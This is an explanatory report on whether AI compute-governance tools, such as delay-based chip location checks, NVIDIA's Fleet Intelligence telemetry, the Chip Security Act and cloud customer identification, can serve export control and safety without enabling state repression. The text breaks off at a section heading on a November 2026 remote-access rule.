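# Can AI monitoring, verification and enforcement tools be separated from repressive use?

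## What it means to separate administrative from repressive use

Governments and companies track where advanced AI chips go, check what large computing clusters do, scan what people ask AI systems, and cut off customers who break the rules. The usual reasons are public safety, national security and the enforcement of export controls. The same records and the power to cut off access could also help a government find or silence its critics. Separability is the degree to which a tool can do its administrative job without giving its operator the means to repress people. It depends on how each tool is designed and who runs it, so it may differ between a chip registry and a conversation scanner.

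### The tools and the people they observe

Many of these tools belong to compute governance, the attempt to regulate AI through the computing power it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed or existing mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement.

A monitoring tool collects information about AI chips, computing workloads, customers or conversations. The simplest example is the billing record of a compute provider, a company that rents out computing power. The provider already records which chips a customer used, for how many hours and with how much electricity.

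Verification means checking that a declared fact is true. Suppose a company declares that its chips are in a permitted country. To check this, a server at a known location sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.

An enforcement tool stops or penalises forbidden use. Providers routinely suspend accounts, for example. Some researchers have suggested building the penalty into the chip. Under one proposal, a chip's performance would fall to 1% of its normal level when its licence expired.

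The operators of these tools are compute providers, chipmakers, AI companies and regulators, and in some treaty proposals an international inspectorate. The people being observed vary much more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, states that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Few private individuals can afford such hardware, so tracking it mostly means watching companies. Conversation scanning covers anyone who types a question, which may be about politics, faith or health.

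### Administrative and repressive use

Administrative use serves a stated safety, regulatory or service purpose under general rules. Repressive use identifies, deters or punishes people for dissent, belief, association or group membership. Neither definition depends on the type of government. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six AI systems in six countries, likewise treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur under any regime.

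One of their cases shows how people can disagree about where the line falls. Amsterdam's welfare department developed SlimmeCheck, an algorithm to detect fraud in welfare applications, which is ordinarily an administrative purpose. In tests, however, the developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or had a non-Western nationality. City officials dismantled it after a series of bias audits. Sania and colleagues put both this case and the policing system that Chinese officials use against Uyghurs in Xinjiang under "boundary control", the drawing of categories that exclude or disadvantage a group. People who judge a tool by its purpose will find that grouping unfair to Amsterdam, but those who judge by effect may not, since belonging to a particular group did make a person more likely to be wrongly suspected.

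A similar difficulty arises when an AI company refers a user's message to the police. The data move in the same way whether local law punishes plans for murder or jokes about the president. An engineer examining the system cannot tell these cases apart, and can establish only what the operator would be able to learn or do, whatever the motive.

### Legibility and the two kinds of state power

In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, the political scientist James C. Scott explained why welfare offices and secret police need much of the same groundwork. He described how states make populations "legible", meaning that an official from outside can identify a person, a plot or a road without a local guide. For example, people in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to the next town the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Those names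 work well locally, but someone injured there who has to direct an ambulance is better served by the state's single name for the road, Route 77.

Permanent surnames served the same purpose. When Florence tried to register its inhabitants in 1427, about a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Surnames were roughly less common where the administration had less presence. Many Tuscans understood the purpose and were slow to cooperate. Scott concluded that any intervention in society requires such a mapping, giving as examples delivering benefits to disabled people and "keeping watch on political enemies".

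One of Scott's examples also suggests how administrative use might be separated from repressive use. From the Directory until 1917, the French state taxed houses by their windows and doors. An assessor could estimate the size of a house by walking around it, and he learned little else about the household. Scott treats this narrow focus as a defect because peasants responded by building dark houses, which did lasting harm to their health, but it is an advantage for privacy. However, Scott's Cato Unbound essay goes on to describe how officials combine narrow observations into an overall view that permits control and manipulation.

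Being illegible to the state does not make people free either, because a state cannot protect people it cannot see. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), described how, in the time of the emperor Justinian, the landlord Flavius Apion's armed retainers beat tenants who displeased him. Apion also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, so the emperor would have had to rely on the offender for information about the abuse.

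The sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in civil society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A Roman emperor had great despotic power and could order almost anyone's death, but he had trouble reaching a man in a distant province. A modern tax office can reach nearly everyone, though it may order very little on its own authority. Classifying states as high or low on each dimension gives four ideal types.

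| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

In these terms, a chip registry or a conversation scanner adds to infrastructural power. The dispute is over whether it also adds to despotic power.

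### Is capacity neutral?

One view is that capacity is neutral and institutions decide how it is used. Mann's table supports this, since the capitalist democracies combine immense reach with weak despotic power. He suggests that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union gave up some reach for their despotism, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. Sania and colleagues found harmful features in democracies and autocracies alike, traced them to choices by developers, administrators and users, and concluded that the harms are not inevitable. On this view, refusing to build the tools also does harm, which could be severe. Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, considers a world in which some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilisation by default. He argues that a general ability to stabilise such a world would require greatly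 amplified preventive policing and global governance. If he is right about the danger, it is unsafe to refuse to build that capacity.

The opposing view is that a state that builds a capacity will eventually use it. Mann's work offers some support for this view. He calls infrastructural and despotic power analytically independent, but concedes that more infrastructural power brings more binding rules, and with them a greater likelihood of despotic power over individuals and perhaps over marginal minorities. He also finds that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen. A tool built in a mild period may therefore still be in use in a harsh one. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), a study of the United States, identifies war as a time when infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, though it also describes that power as reciprocal,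 with benefits for firms and civil society.

A system can move from administrative to repressive use without a coup or war, through function creep, which is the gradual use of a system for purposes other than the one for which its makers introduced it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it more exactly as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each extension looks like a small step, so nobody calls for a decision, yet at some point the system is doing a different job. Koops argues that critics call an expansion "creep" rather than innovation to draw attention to a qualitative change and call for a debate about it, so the label alone does not prove the expansion wrong.

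The two views conflict less than they seem to. Mann's evidence for neutrality compares states at one time, while his evidence against it concerns effects on individuals and minorities, and effects over long periods. In practice, the two views disagree about how long institutions can be trusted to prevent misuse. Someone who trusts them for the life of the tool can accept a rule against misuse, but anyone who doesn't will want the operator to be unable to misuse it.

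### A working test

This report proposes its own test. Let X be the data that a tool collects, f(X) the answer to the safety question, S the sensitive facts about a person, and Y what the operator sees. The tool still serves its safety function if the operator can determine f(X) from Y. The design removes the capacity for repression if Y reveals nothing about S beyond what f(X) already reveals.

Information theory makes this precise. Write I(S;Y) for the average number of bits that Y gives about S. If Y yields f(X), then

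I(S;Y) = I(S;f(X)) + I(S;Y | f(X)).

The term I(S;f(X)) measures how much the answer to the question itself reveals about S. The term I(S;Y | f(X)) measures what a careless design reveals beyond that. Engineers can in principle reduce the second term to zero, but they can't reduce the first. If a government asks whether a user belongs to a banned party, f(X) is S, so no design can answer the question without revealing S.

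In the earlier chip example, the operator needs only a yes or no on whether the chip is in a permitted country, though timings from several servers might locate it far more precisely. "Who is renting this cluster?" is a harder case because the answer is a name, and if the customer is an opposition newspaper, the name reveals the sensitive fact. Asking "Is this customer on the sanctions list?" would reveal much less. A narrower question can therefore protect information that cryptography cannot, and the regulator chooses which question to ask.

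An age check shows the sizes involved. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. "Is this person over 18?" gives at most 1 bit on average. A birth date within a span of 100 years is one of about 36,500 possible days, or about 15 bits. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits. A shop that asks to see the birth date has therefore collected nearly half of what it would need to identify the customer, when a single bit would have done. If it also learns that the customer lives in a certain town of 40,000 people, it gains almost 18 bits more and has about one candidate left. (These figures assume that birth dates are spread evenly, which makes them approximate.)

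Bit-counting has limits that matter for repression:

- Small answers accumulate. An operator who may choose the age limit freely can find the exact birth date in at most 16 yes-or-no questions, by halving the range each time.
- An average hides the rare case. A scanner that flags one user in a million gives almost no information about the typical user, but a flag carries about 20 bits about the person who triggers it.
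- Bits measure quantity and take no account of harm. If the police already know whom they are asking about, one bit on whether she attended a demonstration may be enough to jail her.

The test also covers only what an operator learns, so it misses the risk from a tool like an off-switch, which may collect no information and still be used repressively. For an enforcement tool, the corresponding test is whether the operator can stop the forbidden use without being able to stop anything else. Account suspension clearly fails this test, because a provider can suspend a newspaper by the same procedure it uses to suspend a smuggler.

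### Restriction, removal and conversion

Protection against misuse can take the form of restriction or removal. A restriction leaves the tool's capacity intact but forbids certain uses of it through a rule, permission or contract, such as a law that bars the police from accessing billing records. Removal means the capacity is absent because the tool never collects the data or the operator cannot read them, as with an age check that never receives the birth date.

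Removal is seldom absolute, since an operator with enough time and authority can rebuild a system. It is more useful to ask what the operator would have to change to use the tool for repression. That change is the conversion step. The examples below are hypothetical.

| What the operator must change | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A provider searches the billing records it already holds for a newspaper's account. |
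| A setting | A company adds a political topic to the list its scanner looks for. |
| The software | An update makes chips report their exact position in place of a yes or no. |
| The hardware | A government orders new chips because the existing ones cannot report what it wants to know. |
| What is collected | A service that never recorded birth dates begins to record them. |

Some conversions from administrative to repressive use are harder than others. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip metering, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. A conversion that depended on a comparable hardware change would be slow, expensive and hard to hide. But changing a setting takes minutes and leaves little for outsiders to notice, so the imperceptible change that Koops describes is most likely to happen this way.

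Collecting new data does not always cost more than buying new hardware, and adding a field to a form costs almost nothing. The protection comes from having no past records, since a later government cannot look up facts that a service never recorded. Restricting the use of records gives no such assurance, because whoever repeals the restriction gets the whole archive.

### Warnings from the proponents

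O'Gara and colleagues, who propose such tools, warn that carelessly implemented hardware mechanisms could help governments increase surveillance, infringe on citizens' privacy and suppress legitimate activities. They add that a monitoring agency might gain extensive access to information about the population and control over which AI activities go ahead, and that even an honest agency with such powers would attract attackers. They cite the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency designed it in the 1990s with a backdoor that let government agencies access voice messages once they had established their authority to do so. This requirement restricted the use of a surveillance capability already built into the chip. Objections about privacy and about weaknesses in the technology kept the chip from wide adoption.

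They also argue that concerns about repression should be kept in proportion, because authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, and it is unclear how much AI-chip monitoring would add. This argument is somewhat persuasive for chip monitoring, which reveals little about most citizens, but it is weaker for a country that has not yet built those other systems.

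Their remedies fall at different points on the scale between restriction and removal. Legal limits on who may see the data are restrictions, while mechanisms that disclose only highly specified data come closer to removal. If chips rejected any update that several international parties had not agreed to, it would be harder for one government to change the software alone. Chips could also enforce agreed rules locally and report nothing, which would reduce the flow of data but leave great power with whoever writes the rules.

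Ansari collects similar warnings from earlier work. Sastry and colleagues feared that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse tools such as chip registries, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield warned that intrusive measures could infringe on civil liberties. Ansari thinks that better engineering alone cannot resolve these tensions, and that perfect privacy and perfect verification conflict. The working test supports the first claim wherever the answer to the safety question is itself sensitive. The second claim is too strong as a general rule, because a yes-or-no answer about a chip's location can in principle be reliable while revealing almost nothing about people.

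The more immediate obstacle is that some of the tools are not ready. Ansari rates billing records, workload classification in cooperative data centres and account suspension as deployable now. Verification inside trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that hide data from the machine's operator, still needs research and development before regulators could rely on it for AI training. A regulator acting today would mostly be using tools whose operators can read the data, with rules as the main protection against misuse.

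## Tracking where AI chips are

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers get around the restrictions by having a company buy the chips legally in a third country, such as Malaysia, and then shipping them on. They moved an estimated 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024, according to *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of the bill of that name.

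Inspectors do not always catch diverted chips. In 2026 US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing chips from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. The alleged scheme used falsified paperwork and dummy server shells, and the real servers travelled on after the inspections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (2026).

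A chip that could prove its own location would make this trick harder. But whoever holds the location records also learns where owners keep their chips, which, for a graphics card in a home computer, is the owner's home address.

### Measuring distance by delay

One popular method is the timed challenge described earlier. Erich Grunewald, who studies compute governance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), outlined it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025). A trusted "landmark server" sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. The server confirms that the signature came from that chip's key, then converts the delay in the reply into the chip's maximum distance from the server.

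The signal has to travel out and back in the measured time, so the distance d to the chip is limited by

d ≤ v × t / 2,

where v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km of the server.

Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip's export licence is for Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it. It does not prove the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore and much of Sumatra are also within the circle. A cautious verifier would also allow for a smuggler who sends the reply by microwave link, which is faster than fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, the limit would be 1,500 km,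 still short of Hainan.

The check can overestimate a chip's distance from the server, but it can't underestimate it unless a smuggler extracts the chip's key or corrupts the server. Putting a relay beside the server wouldn't shorten the delay, because the relay lacks the key and has to forward the challenge to the real chip and wait for the answer.

A long delay proves much less than a short one. Congested networks, indirect cable routes and slow signing all add time, so a chip in the right place may fail the check. If 100,000 chips answered a daily check and 0.1% failed for innocent reasons, the verifier would have 100 false alarms a day.

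The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). At fibre speed, this requires a round trip of at most 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign, so the servers would have to be close to the data centres. IAPS estimated that this would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It also said the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Developers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 chips with servers rented from Google, so new servers may not be necessary everywhere. Satellite positioning is a poor substitute because its signals are too weak to pass through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

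Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip was at one moment, and it doesn't work on a chip without a network connection. It doesn't show who is using the chip or for what, so it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia over the internet. The US government addresses that kind of use with separate remote-access rules.

The check is attractive for privacy because the verifier needs only a yes or no on whether the chip is near enough to the server, which reveals almost nothing else about the owner. However, a verifier who keeps the raw delays and chooses the servers freely can learn more. Narrowing the chip's possible location from a circle with a radius of 1,000 km to one of 80 km cuts the area by a factor of about 156. Using the check to locate chips more precisely would require only a change to the verifier's settings, with no modification to the chip. Discarding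 the delays and fixing the choice of servers in advance would make this harder.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

NVIDIA's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, gathers far more than a location check needs. In its general-release announcement, NVIDIA describes the tool as a service for monitoring the health of data-centre chips. The customer installs a small program on each machine. The program streams telemetry to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and the customer views the results on a dashboard.

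| | Delay-based location check | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Data sent** | A signed reply to a challenge | Power use, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, hardware errors, network health, and driver and firmware versions |
| **Frequency** | Once per check | Near real time, with integrity checks daily or on demand |
| **Recipient** | Whoever runs the landmark server | NVIDIA's cloud service |
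| **What it reveals** | The region the chip is in | How hard the machines are working, when, and in what condition |

If the agent sent ten 16-bit readings every minute (NVIDIA does not give these figures), it would send 230,400 bits per chip per day, while a daily location check needs to yield only one bit. Most of the agent's bits would contain no information about any person. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that power readings could reveal when a company trains its AI models. They would not reveal what a newspaper asked a chatbot, and NVIDIA states that the agent collects only data about machines.

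NVIDIA's agent is read-only, so it can't change a machine's settings or switch off a chip, but this doesn't limit what NVIDIA learns from the readings. The agent is also open source. Customers can read its code and write sample output to their own disks to see what it collects, and a customer who examined the code of an update could notice if it collected more. Customers can't check the cloud service this way because NVIDIA has opened only the agent's code, so they have to trust the company about who sees the data there and how long it keeps them. NVIDIA also uses some of the data itself, gathering anonymous fault signals from all its customers to build models that predict failures.

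Fleet Intelligence can also check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. The chip signs measurements of its own state, and the agent sends them to an NVIDIA attestation service, which compares them with expected values and returns a pass or fail. This works on the two newest generations of chips, Vera Rubin and Blackwell. Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper generation but doesn't offer attestation for it. A demonstration of delay-based checks has already used the H100, a Hopper chip, so the lack of attestation seems to be a limit of the product rather than the hardware.

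NVIDIA's release post mentions location only to explain that customers can group machines that share a physical or cloud site. Tom's Hardware reported that the company had developed a way to estimate a chip's location from telemetry and network delay, though it does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

### From health checks to export audits

NVIDIA had earlier objected strongly to built-in controls. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over the H20, a chip that the United States had recently agreed to let NVIDIA sell in China. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned the chip might contain features that could track its location or shut it down. China was worried that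 a foreign government could track or disable chips in its data centres, and an assurance from Washington about how it would use such features would hardly have eased that worry.

NVIDIA responded within days with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), arguing that remote controls built into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. But it accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user", and gave diagnostics and performance monitoring as examples of good practice.

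The first version of the fleet service fitted that description. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced an opt-in tool that customers would install themselves to monitor power, temperature and errors. Customers would manage the telemetry, and NVIDIA repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking technology. It made the tool generally available in May 2026, free of charge.

Participation then became less voluntary. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. Partners receive a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, so a company that refused would be at a commercial disadvantage. NVIDIA had not made clear whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

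On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA now described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The service already covered more than 100,000 chips, and NVIDIA said it would continue to check customers' sites in person. The company has not disclosed what happens to a provider that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

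The company was under heavy political pressure at the time. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a scandal over its ties to Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore that faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. (Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.)

This is function creep, because NVIDIA introduced the service to keep chips running and about a year later required some customers to use it to prove that they were complying with export law. The case only partly fits Koops's definition, which requires that people hardly notice the change. NVIDIA announced the last step in a press release, but the earlier condition for partner status became public through unnamed sources, and the agent looks much the same to the engineer who installs it, although its purpose has changed.

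The requirement applies to companies based on their business and location, and its stated aim is to stop smuggling. It does not single out anyone for their beliefs or associations, so it is not repression.

To gauge how close the tool has come to repressive use, suppose a government wanted to locate a foreign cloud company's chips because the company hosts an opposition newspaper. The table shows what would have had to change at each stage for the tool to allow this, judging by public descriptions of it.

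| Date | Status of the tool | Conversion step |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | NVIDIA supports optional software and rejects built-in controls | What is collected: NVIDIA has yet to announce a service that gathers fleet data |
| December 2025 | Opt-in health monitoring, in development | The software: the cloud company would have to install the agent |
| May 2026 | General release, free of charge | A setting, if the company has enrolled but does not share its location |
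| Early November 2026 | Reported condition of partner status in Southeast Asia | A setting, and refusing to enrol now has a cost |
| 30 November 2026 | Requirement for neoclouds outside the United States | Nothing, where the company already supplies its location for audits |

To identify the newspaper, the government would also need the cloud company's billing records, because the agent collects data about machines and not about who is using them. In its announcement, NVIDIA does not specify what BIS will see during an audit. An auditor who can browse the dashboard would learn how busy every machine is, which is much more than a list of chips marked "confirmed" or "not confirmed" would show. NVIDIA also announced a national security team, with members who previously held government positions, that will work with the intelligence community. It did not say whether that team will have access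 to Fleet Intelligence data.

### The Chip Security Act

A company can change its own policy, but Congress may soon make chip tracking a legal duty. Cotton (2025), in the Senate bill *Chip Security Act*, proposed that exported AI chips carry a means of verifying their location. The bill's supporters then softened it, and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists site audits and company certifications as alternatives to delay-based checks. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman said the bill is meant to give the United States confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military.

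*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, June 2026) proposed a further revision to the annual defence bill. The two ends of this process differ in several ways that matter for surveillance.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What chips need** | Location verification within 180 days | Within a year, a way to verify whether someone has diverted the chip, such as audits, certified inventories or delay-based checks |
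| **Reports to BIS** | Compulsory when a licence holder has credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | At Commerce's discretion, when a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip, or when there is evidence of tampering |
| **Government register** | Commerce may record each chip's location and current end-user | The same |
| **Who may have to supply register data** | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the exported chips |
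| **Products** | Chips and computers in certain export classes | Only products designed or marketed for data centres |

The Senate bill required a company to report when it learned that something was wrong. Huizenga's June amendment in the House would let Commerce demand a report when a check merely fails to show that all is well. Delay-based checks can fail for innocent reasons, so this could send BIS information about many honest customers. The amendment reduces the problem by requiring Commerce to allow a reasonable time to verify the result or repair the mechanism. Its reporting rule is also milder than the one in the committee's March version, which was compulsory (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

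The register raises a larger concern because it would exist whether or not anyone suspected a violation. Huizenga's amendment sets no time limit for keeping the records and does not confine their use to export enforcement. It applies the confidentiality section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but that section mainly restricts release to the public and does not bar use within the government. When Commerce later develops stronger mechanisms, it must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. It must also propose how the rules would work in countries with data-protection laws. None of these provisions imposes purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one.

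The amendment does not define "end-user". If the term means the company that runs the chips, the register would list data-centre operators. If Commerce extended it to customers who rent the chips, the register could show which machines a newspaper or campaign group was using.

Congress had not passed the Act by 4 December 2026. That day, Maggie Eastland reported in Bloomberg that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include it in the defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the text had changed very little, but negotiators had not yet released it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law, though its final wording could still differ from the June amendment on any of these points. Reuters reported that month, in a summary carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that chipmakers would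 have to track their processors' locations. The June text is less strict, since periodic audits would be enough if Commerce accepted them.

### Consumer graphics cards

Data-centre chips are usually in industrial buildings, but gaming cards are in people's homes. An 80-km circle would not identify the house, but the card's reply would carry a network address, and the server's operator could ask the internet provider which subscriber had that address. Repeated checks on a laptop could also show when its owner travelled. Tracking the card would therefore let a state track a person it was watching.

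The Senate bill of May 2025 had no exemption for such cards. PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs* (2025) pointed out that NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, has belonged to two of the bill's export classes since 2023. The bill applied only to exports, so it did not require tracking for cards sold in the United States, but a gamer in Germany could have ended up with a card that reported its location.

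Huizenga's amendment excludes consumer cards by leaving out products that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, and it directs Commerce to keep the definition up to date so that they stay excluded. Fleet Intelligence also supports only data-centre chips. The amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States. It could still cover small organisations abroad, since a university department or newspaper that bought a data-centre chip for its own server room would own a covered product.

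Exempting gaming cards means that some smuggling will go undetected. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted processors moving through Southeast Asia, including the AD102 series, to which the RTX 4090 belongs. The exemption still seems reasonable, because the alternative is to keep location records on many people who have nothing to do with smuggling.

### The dispute over location checks

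The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a location check reveals less than the telemetry that chip operators already gather. It says the data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only after finding credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The check itself does reveal less, but most operators gather telemetry to run their own machines, which differs from reporting it to a chipmaker or a government. NVIDIA has also combined the location check with telemetry, so a foreign neocloud that has to prove its location must install an agent that streams the other telemetry too.

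The second claim omits the register that both the Senate bill and the June amendment would let Commerce keep, recording the location and end-user of every covered chip. Both would also let Commerce compel companies to supply this information. The group also says that the Act forbids kill switches, but the clause it cites only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring them.

In August 2025, NVIDIA objected mainly to remote controls built into hardware. Delay-based checks don't need such controls, as Transformer observed, and developers could add the checks through a software update. Transformer suggested that NVIDIA's deeper worry was losing the trust of customers abroad, and the H20 affair shows that this risk was real. Foreign buyers who distrust American chips may buy from Huawei instead, and the United States would then learn nothing about where their chips are.

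Trade associations also told Congress that chip tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible, and that many data centres have no outside network connection. Later versions of the Act address the lack of connections by allowing audits. NVIDIA's decision to rely on Fleet Intelligence for export audits weakens the claim that tracking is untested or infeasible, but 100,000 chips belonging to cooperative customers are not much of a test. A smuggler would remove the tracking agent, and investigators would then have to work out whether a chip that had stopped reporting was in China or in a repair shop.

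Some critics are more concerned about what a location requirement could lead to. Export Compliance Daily reported that technology policy experts feared more intrusive mechanisms on chips would follow. The Senate bill gave them good reason for this fear, because it required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to alter how illicitly acquired chips function. If Commerce found additional mechanisms appropriate, it had to require them, and it could justify them by any national security or foreign policy objective it considered appropriate.

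Huizenga's amendment names neither method and makes further requirements optional. It also says the Act does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks. These are real concessions to the critics, but Commerce may still study any other method of preventing unauthorised use.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might obtain the locations of chips in American military and government systems, because manufacturers would sell the same chips at home and abroad. Such an attacker could steal much less from a check that returned only a yes or no and stored no delay measurements than from a central register of chip locations.

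Rehman, a blogger who supports the Act and disclaims any legal expertise, wants Congress to make that register compulsory, partly because its records could later help verify an international treaty on AI. That use would be administrative and perhaps valuable, but it would also give inspectors from other countries a reason to consult records that Commerce had collected to catch smugglers.

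## Checking who uses large computing clusters, and for what

Compute providers are the companies best placed to know who is using a chip, and for what, because they own the machines and bill the customers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. Providers would keep records of computing use, verify what customers declare and sometimes refuse service to those who break the rules.

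The precedents Heim and colleagues cite include airlines, which verify passengers' identities; telecoms companies, which some governments require to retain data on what customers do; and banks, which check who is moving money. These systems all cover large numbers of ordinary people. Heim and colleagues want a much smaller one, aimed at the few customers who build or run the most advanced models. Whether it could stay small depends largely on whether providers count operations or record identities.

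### What a provider can learn from outside

A provider keeps billing records and can measure the power its chips draw and the network traffic between them without opening a customer's files. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use such data, most of which they already have, to identify the type of workload and the amount of computation it used.

The two main types of AI workload are training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs a finished model to answer users. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks and exchange results after every step, so power use stays high day and night and network traffic follows a regular pattern. Inference usually runs on smaller groups of chips, and its load follows users' habits, rising in the day and falling at night. A provider can detect this difference without learning what the model is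 about.

A customer could disguise a training run by adding pauses or dummy traffic, and Heim and colleagues list evasion among the unsolved problems. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to distinguish training a model from running one, because the model generates huge numbers of answers during training.

A provider can't tell from power use and network traffic what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. The provider could verify such details now only by reading the customer's code and data, though trusted execution environments might eventually let customers prove them without revealing the rest of their code and data.

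### How a size threshold works

The total computation C in a training run is

C = N × r × T,

where N is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each chip performs per second, and T is the time in seconds.

NVIDIA's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, it performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A company that trains a model on 25,000 of these chips for 116 days, or about 10^7 seconds, would use 25,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 10^7 = 10^26 operations. That was the main reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $140 million.

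Someone with a single H100 would need about 7,900 years to reach the same total. A threshold this high leaves out almost all individuals, as well as newspapers, campaign groups and most companies. The regulator has no reason to collect their data, so they don't have to trust anyone to handle it properly.

This protection lasts only as long as the threshold stays high, and a regulator can lower it by changing one number. If the threshold were 10^22 operations, a single H100 would reach it in about 290 days, at a cost of roughly $14,000. Regulators could have good safety reasons for lowering it, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same capability with less computation.

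Customers can also split a run among ten accounts, each below the threshold. A provider can add the accounts together only if it can tell that they belong to the same customer. If the customer uses several providers, those providers have to compare records. A system that at first only counted operations may therefore also have to collect customers' names.

### What customer identification adds

Banks call checking a customer's identity "know your customer", or KYC. Executive Order 14110 extended the practice to cloud computing. It directed the Commerce Department to require American providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models.

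Commerce proposed a rule to this effect in January 2024. Providers would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and network addresses. The reporting duty applied only to very large training runs, but the identification duty had no size threshold, so it would have covered a student in Nairobi who rented one chip for an afternoon. It would also have affected Americans, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

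Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the order's duties to domestic customers, but only those using enough computing power to develop frontier models. This would have been narrower than the system Commerce proposed for foreigners.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

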